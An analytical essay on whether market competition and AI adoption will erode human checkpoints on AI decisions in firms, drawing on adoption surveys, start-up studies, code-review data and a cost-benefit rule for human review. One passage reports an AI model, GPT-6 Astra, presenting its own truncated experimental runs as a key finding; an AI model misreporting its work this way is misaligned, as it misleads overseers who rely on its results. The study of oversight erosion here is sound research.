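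The American plant data give a rough idea of how large a growth advantage is realistic. An advantage of 16 percentage points a year, the highest in the table of plants, would take entrants from 2% to half of a market in about 24 years. At 9 points it would take 43 years, and at 3 points it would take 130. But the plants with those advantages had a productivity lead of almost 50%. If dropping human review raised productivity by 5%, and growth responded to productivity as it did for young high-tech firms in the 2000s, the advantage would be about 1.1 points a year and the shift would take about 350 years.

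Such a forecast could be far too slow. In steel, minimills took over the bar market with only a modest lead in productivity, as companies kept building new ones. The estimates by Decker and colleagues follow plants that already exist. If investors keep founding firms of a certain kind, that kind can spread much faster than a typical one of those firms grows.

### Whether AI-run firms would grow faster than earlier firms

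Firms with few checkpoints would need a growth advantage of about 39% a year to increase their market share from 2% to 50% in ten years. That is more than twice the highest figure for American plants and more than four times the figure for young high-tech firms in the 2000s.

Individual firms often grow this fast for a while. Average sales at American businesses founded in 2004 grew about 2.6-fold in the first full year, probably partly because many had been open for only some of 2004. Sales then grew about 45% in the second year and about 15% in the third. The financial crisis later cut growth further, but most of the slowdown came before it. A group of AI-run firms would have to avoid this slowdown for a decade, either because its existing members kept growing fast or because new firms kept joining.

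A firm that doubles its business normally has to find, train and organize more people. An AI-run firm could avoid much of this work by running more copies of the same software, as Patel describes in an essay on automated firms. If productive firms have grown slowly because adjusting a workforce is difficult, the historical figures would be a poor guide to firms with hardly any workforce.

The plant data partly test that idea, because firms can also expand by buying equipment. Among young high-tech firms in the 1990s, a plant with productivity one standard deviation above average invested in equipment at a rate 8 percentage points higher than the average plant. After 2000, the gap was about 3 points. Investment had become less responsive to productivity, as hiring had, so difficulties with staff can't be the whole explanation. In the rest of manufacturing, however, investment became more responsive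 in the 1990s and stayed that way. Factory equipment also takes longer to install than rented computing power.

Even a firm with unlimited capacity has to win customers. In a hypothetical insurance market, 15% of policyholders shop around each year and the rest renew. AI-run insurers with 2% of the market could gain a growth advantage of 30% by winning about 6% of the shoppers, three times their existing share. To keep that advantage, they would have to win about 52% of the shoppers once they had 20% of the market, and all of them once they had half. Even if they won every shopper from the start, which is very unlikely, they would need more than four years to reach half the market.

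The limit is looser where customers choose a supplier for each purchase, as with online advertising or parcel delivery, and tighter where a contract lasts ten years. Insurers and banks also need more capital as they grow, and often a licence for each new territory. AI does little to remove these limits. The evidence may also mislead because economists often measure firms' growth by counting jobs. An AI-run firm could take a large part of a market without hiring many people, and employment records would hardly show it. Garcia-Macia and colleagues found similar patterns when they used manufacturers' value added instead of jobs, but their data came from 2002 to 2012, when growing factories still usually needed more workers.

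### Why slow selection may not protect oversight

The 78-year estimate for a growth advantage of 5% assumes that incumbents never copy the entrants. If incumbents instead remove the human checkpoints each year from a tenth of the business that still has them, firms and departments with few checkpoints would handle half the market's business after about six years. If incumbents converted only 2% a year, reaching half would take just over 20 years. With 10% conversion and no growth advantage, it would take less than seven.

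Incumbents can often buy the software that lets entrants expand quickly, and from the same suppliers. As more incumbents bought it, the entrants' growth advantage would shrink, but human oversight would still fall across the industry.

Selection may look weak in past data partly because slower firms usually catch up before many of their customers leave, so little business moves however intense the competition. Dosi and colleagues attribute most productivity growth to change within firms, which includes imitation as well as firms' own ideas. Larger firms accounted for most of this improvement, so the companies with the most decisions to automate may also be the quickest to change how they make those decisions. The data can't show how much of the improvement came from copying or from fear of new rivals.

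Weak selection gives incumbents some freedom to keep human oversight. Suppose human review lowers a firm's productivity by 5%, and growth responds to productivity as it did among young high-tech firms in the 2000s, where the response was relatively strong. The firm would then grow about one percentage point a year more slowly than it would without the review. Owners who value oversight could accept that for a long time without losing the business. But they would give up the savings from removing the review every year, and managers whose pay depends on profit would have a reason to remove it even if no customer had left.

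## Whether new firms or established ones are leading the use of AI

The argument that competition from new firms will eliminate human checkpoints depends on new firms adopting AI first and established firms following. In the United States, large firms currently use AI the most, and nearly all of them are established. New firms have multiplied in the industries where AI is most useful, but most of them are very small. The AI-native ones may still lead in changing how firms are organized.

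### Large firms use AI more than small ones

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it also asked what they used it for. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found from the answers that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or accounting. These firms employed 32% of the workers at businesses the survey covers. AI use was most common among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, at 50% to 60%.

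Use has grown since then. In *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a summary of the Census figures, the consultancy Kent Applied gives a national rate of 24.6% for the two weeks to 4 October 2026. In December, Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) put it at about a quarter.

Large firms still lead in the use of AI. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six surveys up to early October and found that 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI, compared with 34% of those with 100 to 249 and 28% of those with 50 to 99. In each smaller group, the figure was between 21% and 24%. Firms with one to four employees used AI slightly more than those with five to nineteen. The survey excludes businesses with no employees, so it misses most people who run a business alone with AI's help.

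Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI had it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing, business strategy, and IT. Two thirds said AI only helped workers with their tasks and did not replace any. Among firms that had replaced tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. If a fifth of all firms use AI, at most about 7% have replaced any task with it and about 2% have replaced more than a small number, and even those firms may have kept their checkpoints.

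### Why surveys give such different figures

Other measures of AI use give much higher figures than the Census survey.

| Source | What it counts | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census survey | Firms | December 2025 | 18% |
| Census survey | Firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
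| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms, weighted by employment | November 2025 | 78% |
| Ramp AI Index | Businesses that paid for any AI product that month | September 2026 | 56% |

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, compares the first three surveys. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but have only about 27% of the jobs, while those with 250 or more make up 0.9% of firms and have 56% of the jobs. Allen thinks this explains a considerable share of the gap between 18% and 78%. But weighting the Census figure by employment raises it only to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap. Most of the rest probably comes from differences in the surveys' questions and respondents.

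The senior executives who answer the Survey of Business Uncertainty may feel pressure to report that their firms use AI. In the Census survey, about one respondent in ten doesn't know whether the business uses it. The Census question has also changed. It used to ask only about AI in "producing goods or services", and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that about 10% of firms said yes in late 2025. In November 2025, the Census Bureau widened the question to any business function, and the figure rose to about 18%. Since 19 October 2026, the question has asked about "Super Intelligence", a change Willison traces to an executive order. The new name may have affected the latest results.

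Payment records avoid the problem of wording but have other limits. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half of businesses paid for AI in September 2026. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that this figure covers businesses in the records of one payment company, Ramp, and counts a payment of any size. A firm with a single $20 subscription would be counted, whether it used AI to draft emails or to run its pricing.

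Allen finds that the largest firms have the highest rates of AI use in both the Census survey and the survey of executives, so the differences between the surveys matter less in judging which firms are ahead.

### Young firms may be ahead of old firms of the same size

The Census Bureau publishes its results by firm size, industry and place, but not by age, and size is an imperfect guide to age. Large firms are nearly all established, because few firms reach 250 employees in their first years. But small firms can be new or established, so a software start-up founded last month is in the same size group as a family plumbing business founded in 1980.

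The surveys that look at firms' age find that younger firms use AI more. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (*Firm Data on AI*, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of the firms used AI. Use was higher at larger, more productive and better-paying firms, and lower at older ones. *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024) used a survey from 2018, before ChatGPT's release, and found that younger firms were already more likely to use AI than older firms of the same size in the same industry.

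Large firms can be more likely to use AI than small ones while young firms are more likely to use it than old firms of the same size. Suppose that 20% of small old firms and 40% of large old firms use AI, and that young firms of either size are 5 percentage points more likely to use it. If large firms have 70% of the jobs among old firms but only 10% among young ones, then AI-using firms employ 34% of workers at old firms and 27% of workers at young ones. A worker or a customer is therefore more likely to find AI at an established firm, because established firms are so much bigger. An industry's oversight level depends on market share, so comparing shares of employment is closer to what matters for oversight than comparing firms of the same size.

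So far, executives report small effects from using AI. More than 90% of those whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed said that AI had not changed employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% said the same of productivity. They expect AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. If firms' sales respond to productivity as weakly as they did in the data of Dosi and colleagues, a gain of that size would produce a one-time increase in sales of about 0.3%. However, the survey doesn't cover brand-new firms, which are the most likely to have organized themselves differently.

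### More new firms, most of them small

AI seems to have made it easier to start a business. An American business needs an employer identification number before it can pay staff, so applications for these numbers give an early count of new firms. *Firm Entry and AI Exposure* (Gallacher, 2026) compared applications in 19 sectors before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 with those in March 2026. It ranked the sectors by an index of how much their work overlaps with what AI can do, from about −2 for farming to +2 for finance and insurance. Applications grew by about 15 percentage points more for each extra point on the index.

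The timing fits an effect of AI that grew as the technology improved. A small difference between sectors appeared in early 2023, faded for about a year, then returned in spring 2024 and kept widening. But Gallacher can't rule out other causes, such as remote work, which also favours office-based industries. When he divided the economy into 83 industries, the link disappeared unless he gave larger industries more weight.

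Finance and insurance doesn't fit the argument about entrants well. It is the sector most exposed to AI, but its business applications rose by less than 7%, compared with 46% in professional services. A new insurer needs a licence and enough capital to pay claims, while a consultant can start work with a laptop. New firms may find it hardest to enter the sectors where an AI's decisions are most likely to need checking.

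Bena, Bian and Giannetti (2026), in *Prompted to Start*, measured each industry's exposure to AI by how much it relies on the tasks people use AI for. They used data from Anthropic on how often its Claude users ask for help with each of about 19,000 work tasks. They then compared the change in start-up formation in highly exposed industries with the change in less exposed ones over the same period, to cancel out anything that affected all industries equally. Start-up formation rose by 20% more in the highly exposed industries. The new firms there were about 25% smaller than before, but there were enough of them to raise total employment in new firms by 7%.

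The pattern is similar in China. Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI as "Co-founder"*, studied more than 12 million firms registered between 2021 and 2024. They divided the country into cells of about 5 square kilometres and compared cells where someone had filed an AI patent in the 2010s with other cells in the same city. After ChatGPT's release, each cell with AI patents gained about five extra new firms per quarter, which added up to 6% of all new firms nationally. Patents in other fields did not predict a similar rise, so the effect seems to come from local knowledge of AI rather than innovation in general.

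All of the extra Chinese firms were small, with registered capital of less than 1 million yuan, while registrations of larger firms fell. Cai and colleagues conclude that generative AI promotes competition, but a registration doesn't show that a new firm has taken any business from an incumbent. Larger new firms may be best placed to do that.

Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, found a similar shift towards more and smaller investments among venture capitalists. After ChatGPT's release, those who had specialized in exposed markets made 7% more investments, and the average first round was 12% smaller. The number of start-ups in exposed markets rose by 6%. This is well below the 20% Bena and colleagues report, but Gupta and colleagues counted only the kind of high-growth firm that venture capitalists fund, and they compared combinations of industry and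 state instead of whole industries.

*Generative AI Expands Solo Entrepreneurial Entry, Yet Team Advantage Persists* (Kim and Kang, 2026) examined over 160,000 launches on Product Hunt, a website where people present new products and users vote for them. Launches rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, mainly because more people launched products alone, but teams still dominated the highest rankings. Votes don't measure sales, but the result resembles American retail in the 1990s, when new firms opened many shops while most of the productive shops belonged to existing chains.

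A surge of small firms changes an industry's oversight level very little by itself. Suppose each year's new firms take 1% of an industry's sales and their oversight level is 70 points below the average. They lower the industry's level by 0.7 points a year. If they become 7% larger as a group, as employment did in the study by Bena and colleagues, they lower it by 0.75 points, so the number of new firms matters much less here than how differently they are run.

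### How AI-native start-ups are organized

The most direct evidence comes from *AI-Native Firms* by Kim and Koning (2026). They studied start-ups from 2020 to 2024 in Y Combinator, a programme that funds and trains young companies in batches, and repeated the analysis on American start-ups that received their first venture funding in the same years. The first sample has nearly 2,900 firms and the second has tens of thousands, according to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*.

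Kim and Koning classified each firm as AI-native or not and linked it to records of its employees' jobs and seniority. They compared AI-native firms with other start-ups in the same industry and cohort. A health-care start-up from 2022, for example, was compared with other health-care start-ups from around the same time.

| Characteristic | AI-native firms compared with similar start-ups |
|---|---|
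| Number of employees | 25% lower |
| Engineers' share of staff | 13% higher |
| Managers' share of staff | About 15% lower |
| Entry-level workers' share of staff | About 15% lower |
| Depth of hierarchy | Half a seniority level flatter |
| Valuation | Comparable |

The percentage differences in shares are relative, not in percentage points. If an ordinary start-up has 20 employees and 4 of them are managers, managers make up 20% of its staff. A typical AI-native counterpart would have 15 employees, and 17% of them, between two and three people, would be managers. That is about 36% fewer managers in total. At the same valuation, it would be worth about a third more per employee. Valuations reflect investors' expectations, though, and investors in these years were eager to fund anything related to AI.

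The finding on size is fairly credible because Bena and colleagues also found a 25% gap, using other data and comparing industries rather than individual firms. It is less clear that AI caused the gap. Founders choose whether to build a firm around AI, and those who do may prefer small teams anyway. Gupta and colleagues found that start-ups whose founders could write code cut the most staff after ChatGPT's release. If such founders are also more likely to start AI-native firms, some of the gap comes from the founders, and matching firms by industry and cohort does not remove that part.

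Both of Kim and Koning's samples end in 2024, so they include no firms founded around the AI agents of 2025 and 2026. The samples also contain only start-ups, so the results show how AI-native entrants differ from other entrants, while the argument about oversight depends on how entrants differ from incumbents. The difference from incumbents could be larger, since incumbents have built up layers of management over decades.

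*Organizing Intelligence* (2026) suggests why successful firms might stay small. In its model, AI systems that work well together let a firm produce more with fewer workers, but limited demand stops it from selling much more, so staff numbers can fall as output rises.

### Why fewer managers does not mean fewer human checkpoints

Managers hire people, set budgets and settle disputes, but many never approve an individual decision. For example, a start-up that handles refunds for online shops might have three managers, who look after sales and engineering, while its AI pays every refund without anyone reading the request. Another might have no managers, but one of its two engineers approves each refund. The first firm has an oversight level of 0% and the second has 100%, though someone judging by personnel records would expect the opposite.

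A flatter hierarchy can also leave the oversight level unchanged. If a team leader and a department head both approve each large payment, and the firm abolishes the department head's post, the team leader still approves each one. The firm loses only a second opinion, though that might have caught some errors.

A staff that is 25% smaller could still check everything, since fifteen people could review as many decisions as twenty if each reviewed a third more. They would struggle only if AI greatly increased the number of decisions per employee, which workforce records don't show. HCAMag quotes a suggestion that firms which get their capabilities from AI models "may no longer be constrained by human attention". If a firm did have more decisions than its staff could review, its checkpoints would be among the first things it removed.

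The lower share of junior workers may be more relevant, because junior staff often do the first review of routine cases. But they also do much of the routine work. An AI-native firm may have fewer of them because, for example, AI drafts its contracts while a senior lawyer still reads every one.

The evidence on managers is inconsistent. Gupta and colleagues found that managers and senior staff together gained 0.5 percentage points in their share of start-up jobs in exposed markets. Their study follows whole markets over time, while the other compares AI-native firms with their peers, and the two group jobs differently. Junior employees lose ground in both. If managers were treated as a stand-in for oversight, Gupta and colleagues' results would suggest that it was rising and the other study's that it was falling.

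Researchers would need records of decisions as well as of people to link how a firm is organized to how it oversees its AI. For one common type of decision, such as refunds under $100, a firm's software could show how many the AI made, how many a person approved beforehand or reviewed afterwards, and how often that person changed the result. The last figure would help separate real review from rubber-stamping. Researchers could then match these records to the workforce data that Kim and Koning already use, and test whether firms with fewer managers check fewer decisions.

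A cheaper start would be to add a question to the Census survey asking what share of the AI's decisions in a given function a person approves before they take effect. *A.I. Adoption in America* linked an earlier survey to Census records of firms' ages, so the Bureau could probably do the same with this one. Researchers could then compare the share of decisions people approve at new and old firms of the same size in the same industry.

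### Using AI and redesigning a firm around it

A firm can use AI every day without removing any human checkpoints. If a claims handler asks an AI to summarize a file and then decides the claim, surveys count the firm as an AI user, but its oversight level stays at 100%. The level falls when the firm changes the process so that the AI's decision takes effect without waiting for the handler. Whether firms redesign their processes is therefore a better sign of what will happen to oversight than whether they use AI.

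Bonney and colleagues found a similar distinction in jobs. Firms that used AI in more functions, or invested more in changing their operations for it, were more likely to report cutting jobs because of AI. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks had no significant link with job cuts once the analysis accounted for those two factors. Only 2% of firms reported such cuts, and cutting a job doesn't necessarily remove a human check on AI. Still, the pattern suggests that people are removed from a process when a firm reorganizes it, not when they start using a chatbot.

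New firms seem to be ahead in redesign. Gupta and colleagues followed 94,789 start-ups founded before ChatGPT. They estimate that a firm whose tasks were all exposed to generative AI would have cut its staff by 8%. The average firm had 31% of its tasks exposed, which implies a cut of about 2.5%. The AI-native firms that Kim and Koning studied were 25% smaller than their peers. The comparison is rough because the studies define their groups differently, but it fits the idea that a firm changes much more when its founders plan for AI than when it adopts AI later. The firms Gupta and colleagues followed were also only a few years old and had far less to reorganize than a bank.

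Incumbents still make most of the decisions, so a barely noticeable drop in their oversight can matter about as much as a radically different design at every new firm. Suppose incumbents handle 95% of an industry's decisions and lower the share that humans check from 80% to 78% by letting AI settle a few more routine cases. That would lower the industry's overall share by 1.9 percentage points. If entrants handled the other 5% and checked only 40% of their decisions instead of 80%, they would lower it by 2 points.

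New firms can also spread their designs by selling to established firms, even if they win none of those firms' customers. Kim and Koning find that AI-native firms save on staff largely by building AI into the product they sell, and not just by giving employees AI tools. One of their examples is the start-up FazeShift. According to *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped*, ordinary software leaves unusual cases to an operations department, while FazeShift's AI agents handle those too. Lemonade and Allianz's German pet insurer send uncertain cases to people, so a product like FazeShift's takes over the work where many human checkpoints now are.

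An established insurer that bought such a system would decide whether a person still had to approve the unusual cases. If it accepted the supplier's default settings, its human oversight could fall within months. This would count as adaptation, even though a new firm had designed the system.

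## Whether human checkpoints cost a firm more than they save

When an insurer buys an AI system that can settle claims alone, its managers must decide whether a person will still approve any claims. The founders of an AI-native rival face the same decision when they design their firm. For both, the decision depends first on whether human review costs more than it saves.

### The break-even rule

A firm that bears all the losses from its own mistakes should keep a human checkpoint if

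$$c < p \times d \times L$$

Here $c$ is the cost of checking one decision, including any delay, $p$ is the AI's error rate, $d$ is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and $L$ is the firm's average loss from an uncaught error. The firm has less reason to keep the check when some of the losses fall on other people.

Suppose a review costs an insurer $4, the AI gets 1% of claims wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, and each uncaught error costs $1,000. The average review then saves 0.01 × 0.6 × $1,000, or $6, which is $2 more than it costs. If a better AI gets only 0.5% of claims wrong, the same reviewer has half as many errors to catch, so the average review saves $3 and the insurer loses $1. The review breaks even at an error rate of about 0.67%.

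Better AI can also make reviewing cheaper. If it sets out the evidence clearly enough to cut the cost of a review to $2, the check again saves more than it costs at an error rate of 0.5%. Many programmers already use AI to help them review code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of the developers surveyed used AI to understand proposed software changes or to guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes needed their attention. Firms are more likely to keep human checks if the cost of reviewing falls as fast as the error rate.

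But AI can also do the review. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 70% of the errors for a few cents a claim. Only 0.3% of claims are still wrong when they reach a person, so if that person catches 60% of the remaining errors, the human review saves $1.80 a claim, compared with $6 if nothing else had checked the claims.

Firms can also choose which cases people see. Suppose the AI still gets 1% of claims wrong but can pick out the riskiest tenth, which contains 70% of its errors. In that tenth, 7% of claims are wrong and each review saves $42 before the cost of the review. In the rest, about 0.33% are wrong and each review saves $2 before that cost. On 1,000 claims, the insurer gains $2,000 by reviewing everything but $3,800 by reviewing only the risky tenth. Its oversight level falls from 100% to 10%, although human review was profitable on average and the AI has not improved. Customers and the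 insurer are left with 5.8 errors per 1,000 claims instead of 4.

The loss per error is hard to estimate, particularly for a new firm. Suppose 99 errors in every 100 cost $100 each, and the other costs $90,100. The average is $1,000, as before. Without review, an insurer with a million claims a year would suffer about 100 of the large losses, enough to estimate the average well. A start-up with 1,000 claims a year would suffer about one every ten years. Until then, the average error in its records would cost $100, and a human review would appear to be worth 60 cents. New firms may therefore drop checks that are worth keeping, and look more efficient than their rivals for years.

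Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly overturn 1% of correct decisions, and each mistake costs $250 to fix, the insurer loses about another $2.50 per review. In the original example, this would turn a gain of $2 into a loss of about 50 cents.

### What waiting costs

Ten AI steps of one minute each take 10 minutes. If a person then takes 60 minutes to check the result, the job takes 70 minutes, seven times as long.

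Much of that hour may be time in a queue. If a reviewer needs five minutes to read a case that has waited 55 minutes, the firm could shorten the delay by hiring more reviewers, without weakening the check. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the delay costs. Suppose 2% of customers give up while they wait, and each would have brought in $100 of profit. The delay then costs $2 per case. Adding $4 for the reviewer's time brings the cost of the check to $6, the same amount it saves in the original example.

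Software development offers some of the best evidence on how much human steps hold back AI. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. AI tools led developers to save up to 180% more code changes but release only 30% more finished versions.

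These two figures don't cover the same tools. According to Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers did not estimate an effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software directly. Excluding those agents, the increase in saved changes is about 140%, still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which people have to work on whatever the AI produces before it becomes a finished product. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the AI's output and later human effort is 0.25. This number measures how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 is low. As an illustration, let $A$ be what the AI produces and $H$ the human effort that follows, and give them equal weight. Final output is then

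$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}A^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If $A$ and $H$ both start at 1, doubling the AI's output raises final output by 21%. Even unlimited AI output would raise it by only 26% unless people also did more.

A firm in this position could gain a lot by removing human steps, but review is only one of them. AI agents that work alongside a developer raised the number of proposed changes by 65% but the number of releases by only 20%. Much of the potential gain is therefore lost between proposal and release, when people review changes but also test the product and decide whether it is ready. Faster releases may not earn a firm much. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the main app stores, but no increase in total use of new apps.

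According to the paper, an autonomous agent can write a whole proposed change, but a person still has to review it before it is merged into the main code. The paper does not measure how thorough those reviews are or how often firms skip them.

### A company that doubled its output and reviewed less of it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured what happened to human review at one software company between January 2024 and April 2026, using the records of 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed.

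| Measure | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Changes that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

By the end, the company credited AI with writing about 90% of the changes. The total had grown 3.1-fold, because the company also had more developers, while the number of people reviewing changes had grown only 1.5-fold. People reviewed about 2.4 times as many changes as before, but a smaller share of the total. The number of changes that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold.

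The company's code did not obviously get worse. The share of changes that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) also found no broad decline in quality after open-source projects adopted AI coding agents.

This suggests that the company lost little by cutting human review, but reversals are a weak test. Suppose changes that no person had reviewed were twice as likely to need reversing. When their share of all changes rose from 11% to 32%, the overall rate of reversals would have risen by only 19%. A modest improvement in the AI's code could have hidden that increase. He and colleagues also point out that reversals miss many defects and don't show whether the code has become harder to maintain. And since an AI reviewed most changes by the end,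 the results mainly compare human review with AI review rather than with no review.

Delay seems to have been a large part of the pressure. AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to completion than other changes by the same developer in the same month, after adjusting for size. The company kept up by bypassing human reviewers rather than getting them to review faster. Late in the study, it began letting AI review and approve some changes. Developers interviewed for *Level Up!* similarly said that a growing number of changes led teams to adopt AI review.

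The company is an incumbent whose core product has code dating from 2012, and it cut human review to meet a target its own management had set, so any fall in oversight there was adaptation by an existing firm. But the results also suggest why a new firm might face more pressure to cut review. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 44% in code projects started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, where the effect could be due to chance. A start-up has only new code, so its AI may sooner produce more than its reviewers can check.

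*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI. Throughout the period studied, someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, so a few prolific people probably account for it.

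The study uses the term "fleet operators" for the contributors whose work showed the strongest signs of automation. People reviewed about 50% of these contributors' changes in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, and later reviewed less than 30%. Fleet operators already had less review than others before the agents arrived, so AI can't explain the whole difference. But their review rate fell while the rate for changes made without AI stayed at about 80%.

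In the projects covered by *On Autopilot?* (2026), most changes that people made with AI's help also closed without an explicit review. Contributors who had written little of a project's existing code got their AI-assisted changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. The opposite was true of changes people made without AI. Reviewers following the break-even rule would probably look hardest at changes from the contributors who knew the code least, so the light review of these AI-assisted changes may reflect a shortage of attention more than a judgment that they were safe.

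### Where AI's work still needs a person

Programming is unusually favourable to AI, partly because automated tests can catch many errors. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on the regular work of their employer, the research organization Epoch AI, including designing graphics and planning research projects. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. Hong and colleagues say Epoch would have rejected each piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

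*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported results for those two newer models and four others. None of the six met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

The error rate on this work is so high that a firm would have to check all of it or do it without AI. Some of the errors are also hard to spot. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their output too low, and 22% of the runs were cut off before giving an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the conclusions might have believed it. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have had to examine the experiment's setup, which takes longer than reading the result.

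Epoch has nevertheless partly automated one task, basic chart-making. Hong and colleagues removed it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. A bad chart is easy to spot and redo, so a quick look is enough. Hong and colleagues expect people to hand over more tasks to AI as it reaches the required standard on each. Human review of a task could therefore stay at 100% for years and then fall quickly.

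Freelance work shows a similar gap between AI and professionals, and the gap is closing fast. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test that uses real paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges rated Claude Fable 5's work at least as good as a professional's in 15.8% of projects. When the test came out, the best AI agent reached only 2.5%. Developers have released stronger models since Fable 5, so the current figure is probably higher.

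Both tests use fairly open-ended projects. An insurance claim for spoiled food is much simpler, so these results don't contradict the high rates of automation at insurers. But a new firm that tried to run its whole business, and not just its routine cases, with very few checkpoints would probably deliver a lot of work that clients rejected.

The cost of a mistake also differs greatly between industries. Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, interviewed 18 senior practitioners about how their organizations decide how far to trust AI in software engineering. One designs driver-assistance systems and aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. Another works at an airline crew-planning software company where AI writes 22% of the code in use.

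Bosch and colleagues argue that the authority an organization gives to AI should match its ability to check and contain it. Giving the AI more authority than that is dangerous, and giving it less causes pointless delays. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, and reject the idea that more autonomy is always a sign of progress. Their view fits the break-even rule, which can favour a human check in one industry and not in another, even when both use the same AI. But the rule is harder to apply when failures are extremely rare, because a company can't learn from experience how many its reviewers would catch.

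### Reviewers who catch less over time

The examples so far assume that a reviewer catches a fixed share of errors, but that share may fall as people rely more on AI. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more a system can do, the less prepared its human operator is to step in when it fails, which she called an irony of automation.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this idea to AI agents. An agent that repeatedly asks for permission wears its user down, until the user approves requests without reading them closely. It also produces plans and records of its actions faster than anyone can follow. Users do less of the work themselves, so they lose the skills needed to notice when something is wrong. People who learn a job with AI's help may never develop those skills.

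Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use user approval to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired users approve anything that sounds confident and is easy to skim, developers may end up with systems that produce more such output, making careful review even harder.

A falling catch rate would quickly make human review unprofitable. In the insurance example, a review saves $6 when the AI gets 1% of claims wrong and the reviewer catches 60% of the errors. If the AI's error rate halves and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 30%, the review saves only $1.50. Better AI would then reduce the value of review both by leaving fewer errors and by making people worse at finding them.

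Dropping a check that catches few errors does little harm. If reviewers catch only 5% of errors at the original error rate, a review saves 50 cents and costs $4. The insurer gains $3.50 a claim by dropping the review, and only one more claim in 2,000 goes wrong. If many of today's human checks are this weak, a large fall in the oversight level would cause a much smaller loss of protection.

It is uncertain how weak human checkpoints are. Mitchell and colleagues draw on decades of research into automation, but they do not estimate how quickly people who supervise AI agents become worse at catching errors. Some of their evidence on recent systems comes from programmers' own accounts. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but this is little evidence of how well a claims handler would spot a fraudulent invoice.

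Mitchell and colleagues discuss the objection that people will learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, often partway through a long plan. Another objection is that better explanations and activity logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that these would help, but argue that people rarely study explanations in detail and may trust the AI more because of them, even when the explanations are wrong.

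The company that He and colleagues studied shows some of the expected pattern. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled, which could be a sign of fatigue. But people wrote about 9% more comments on AI-written changes than on the same developer's other changes, after adjusting for size, so reviewers had not stopped reading AI's code. They may have had too much of it to examine closely, in which case more reviewers would help more than better-trained ones.

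### Making a human check worth its cost

A firm with weak reviewers can improve the check instead of dropping it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in the AI's output to see whether reviewers notice them. If an insurer planted 60 errors and its staff caught 12, it would know that they caught about 20%, at least for errors of that kind. It could then use that rate to work out what the check was worth.

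They also recommend that reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's, so that its answer doesn't influence them. Employers could rotate staff between tasks, give them breaks, and stop rewarding them for the number of cases they approve. Reviewers should not benefit when the AI's work is approved. Some of these measures have drawbacks. Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and there is early evidence that users dislike systems designed to stop them relying too much on AI.

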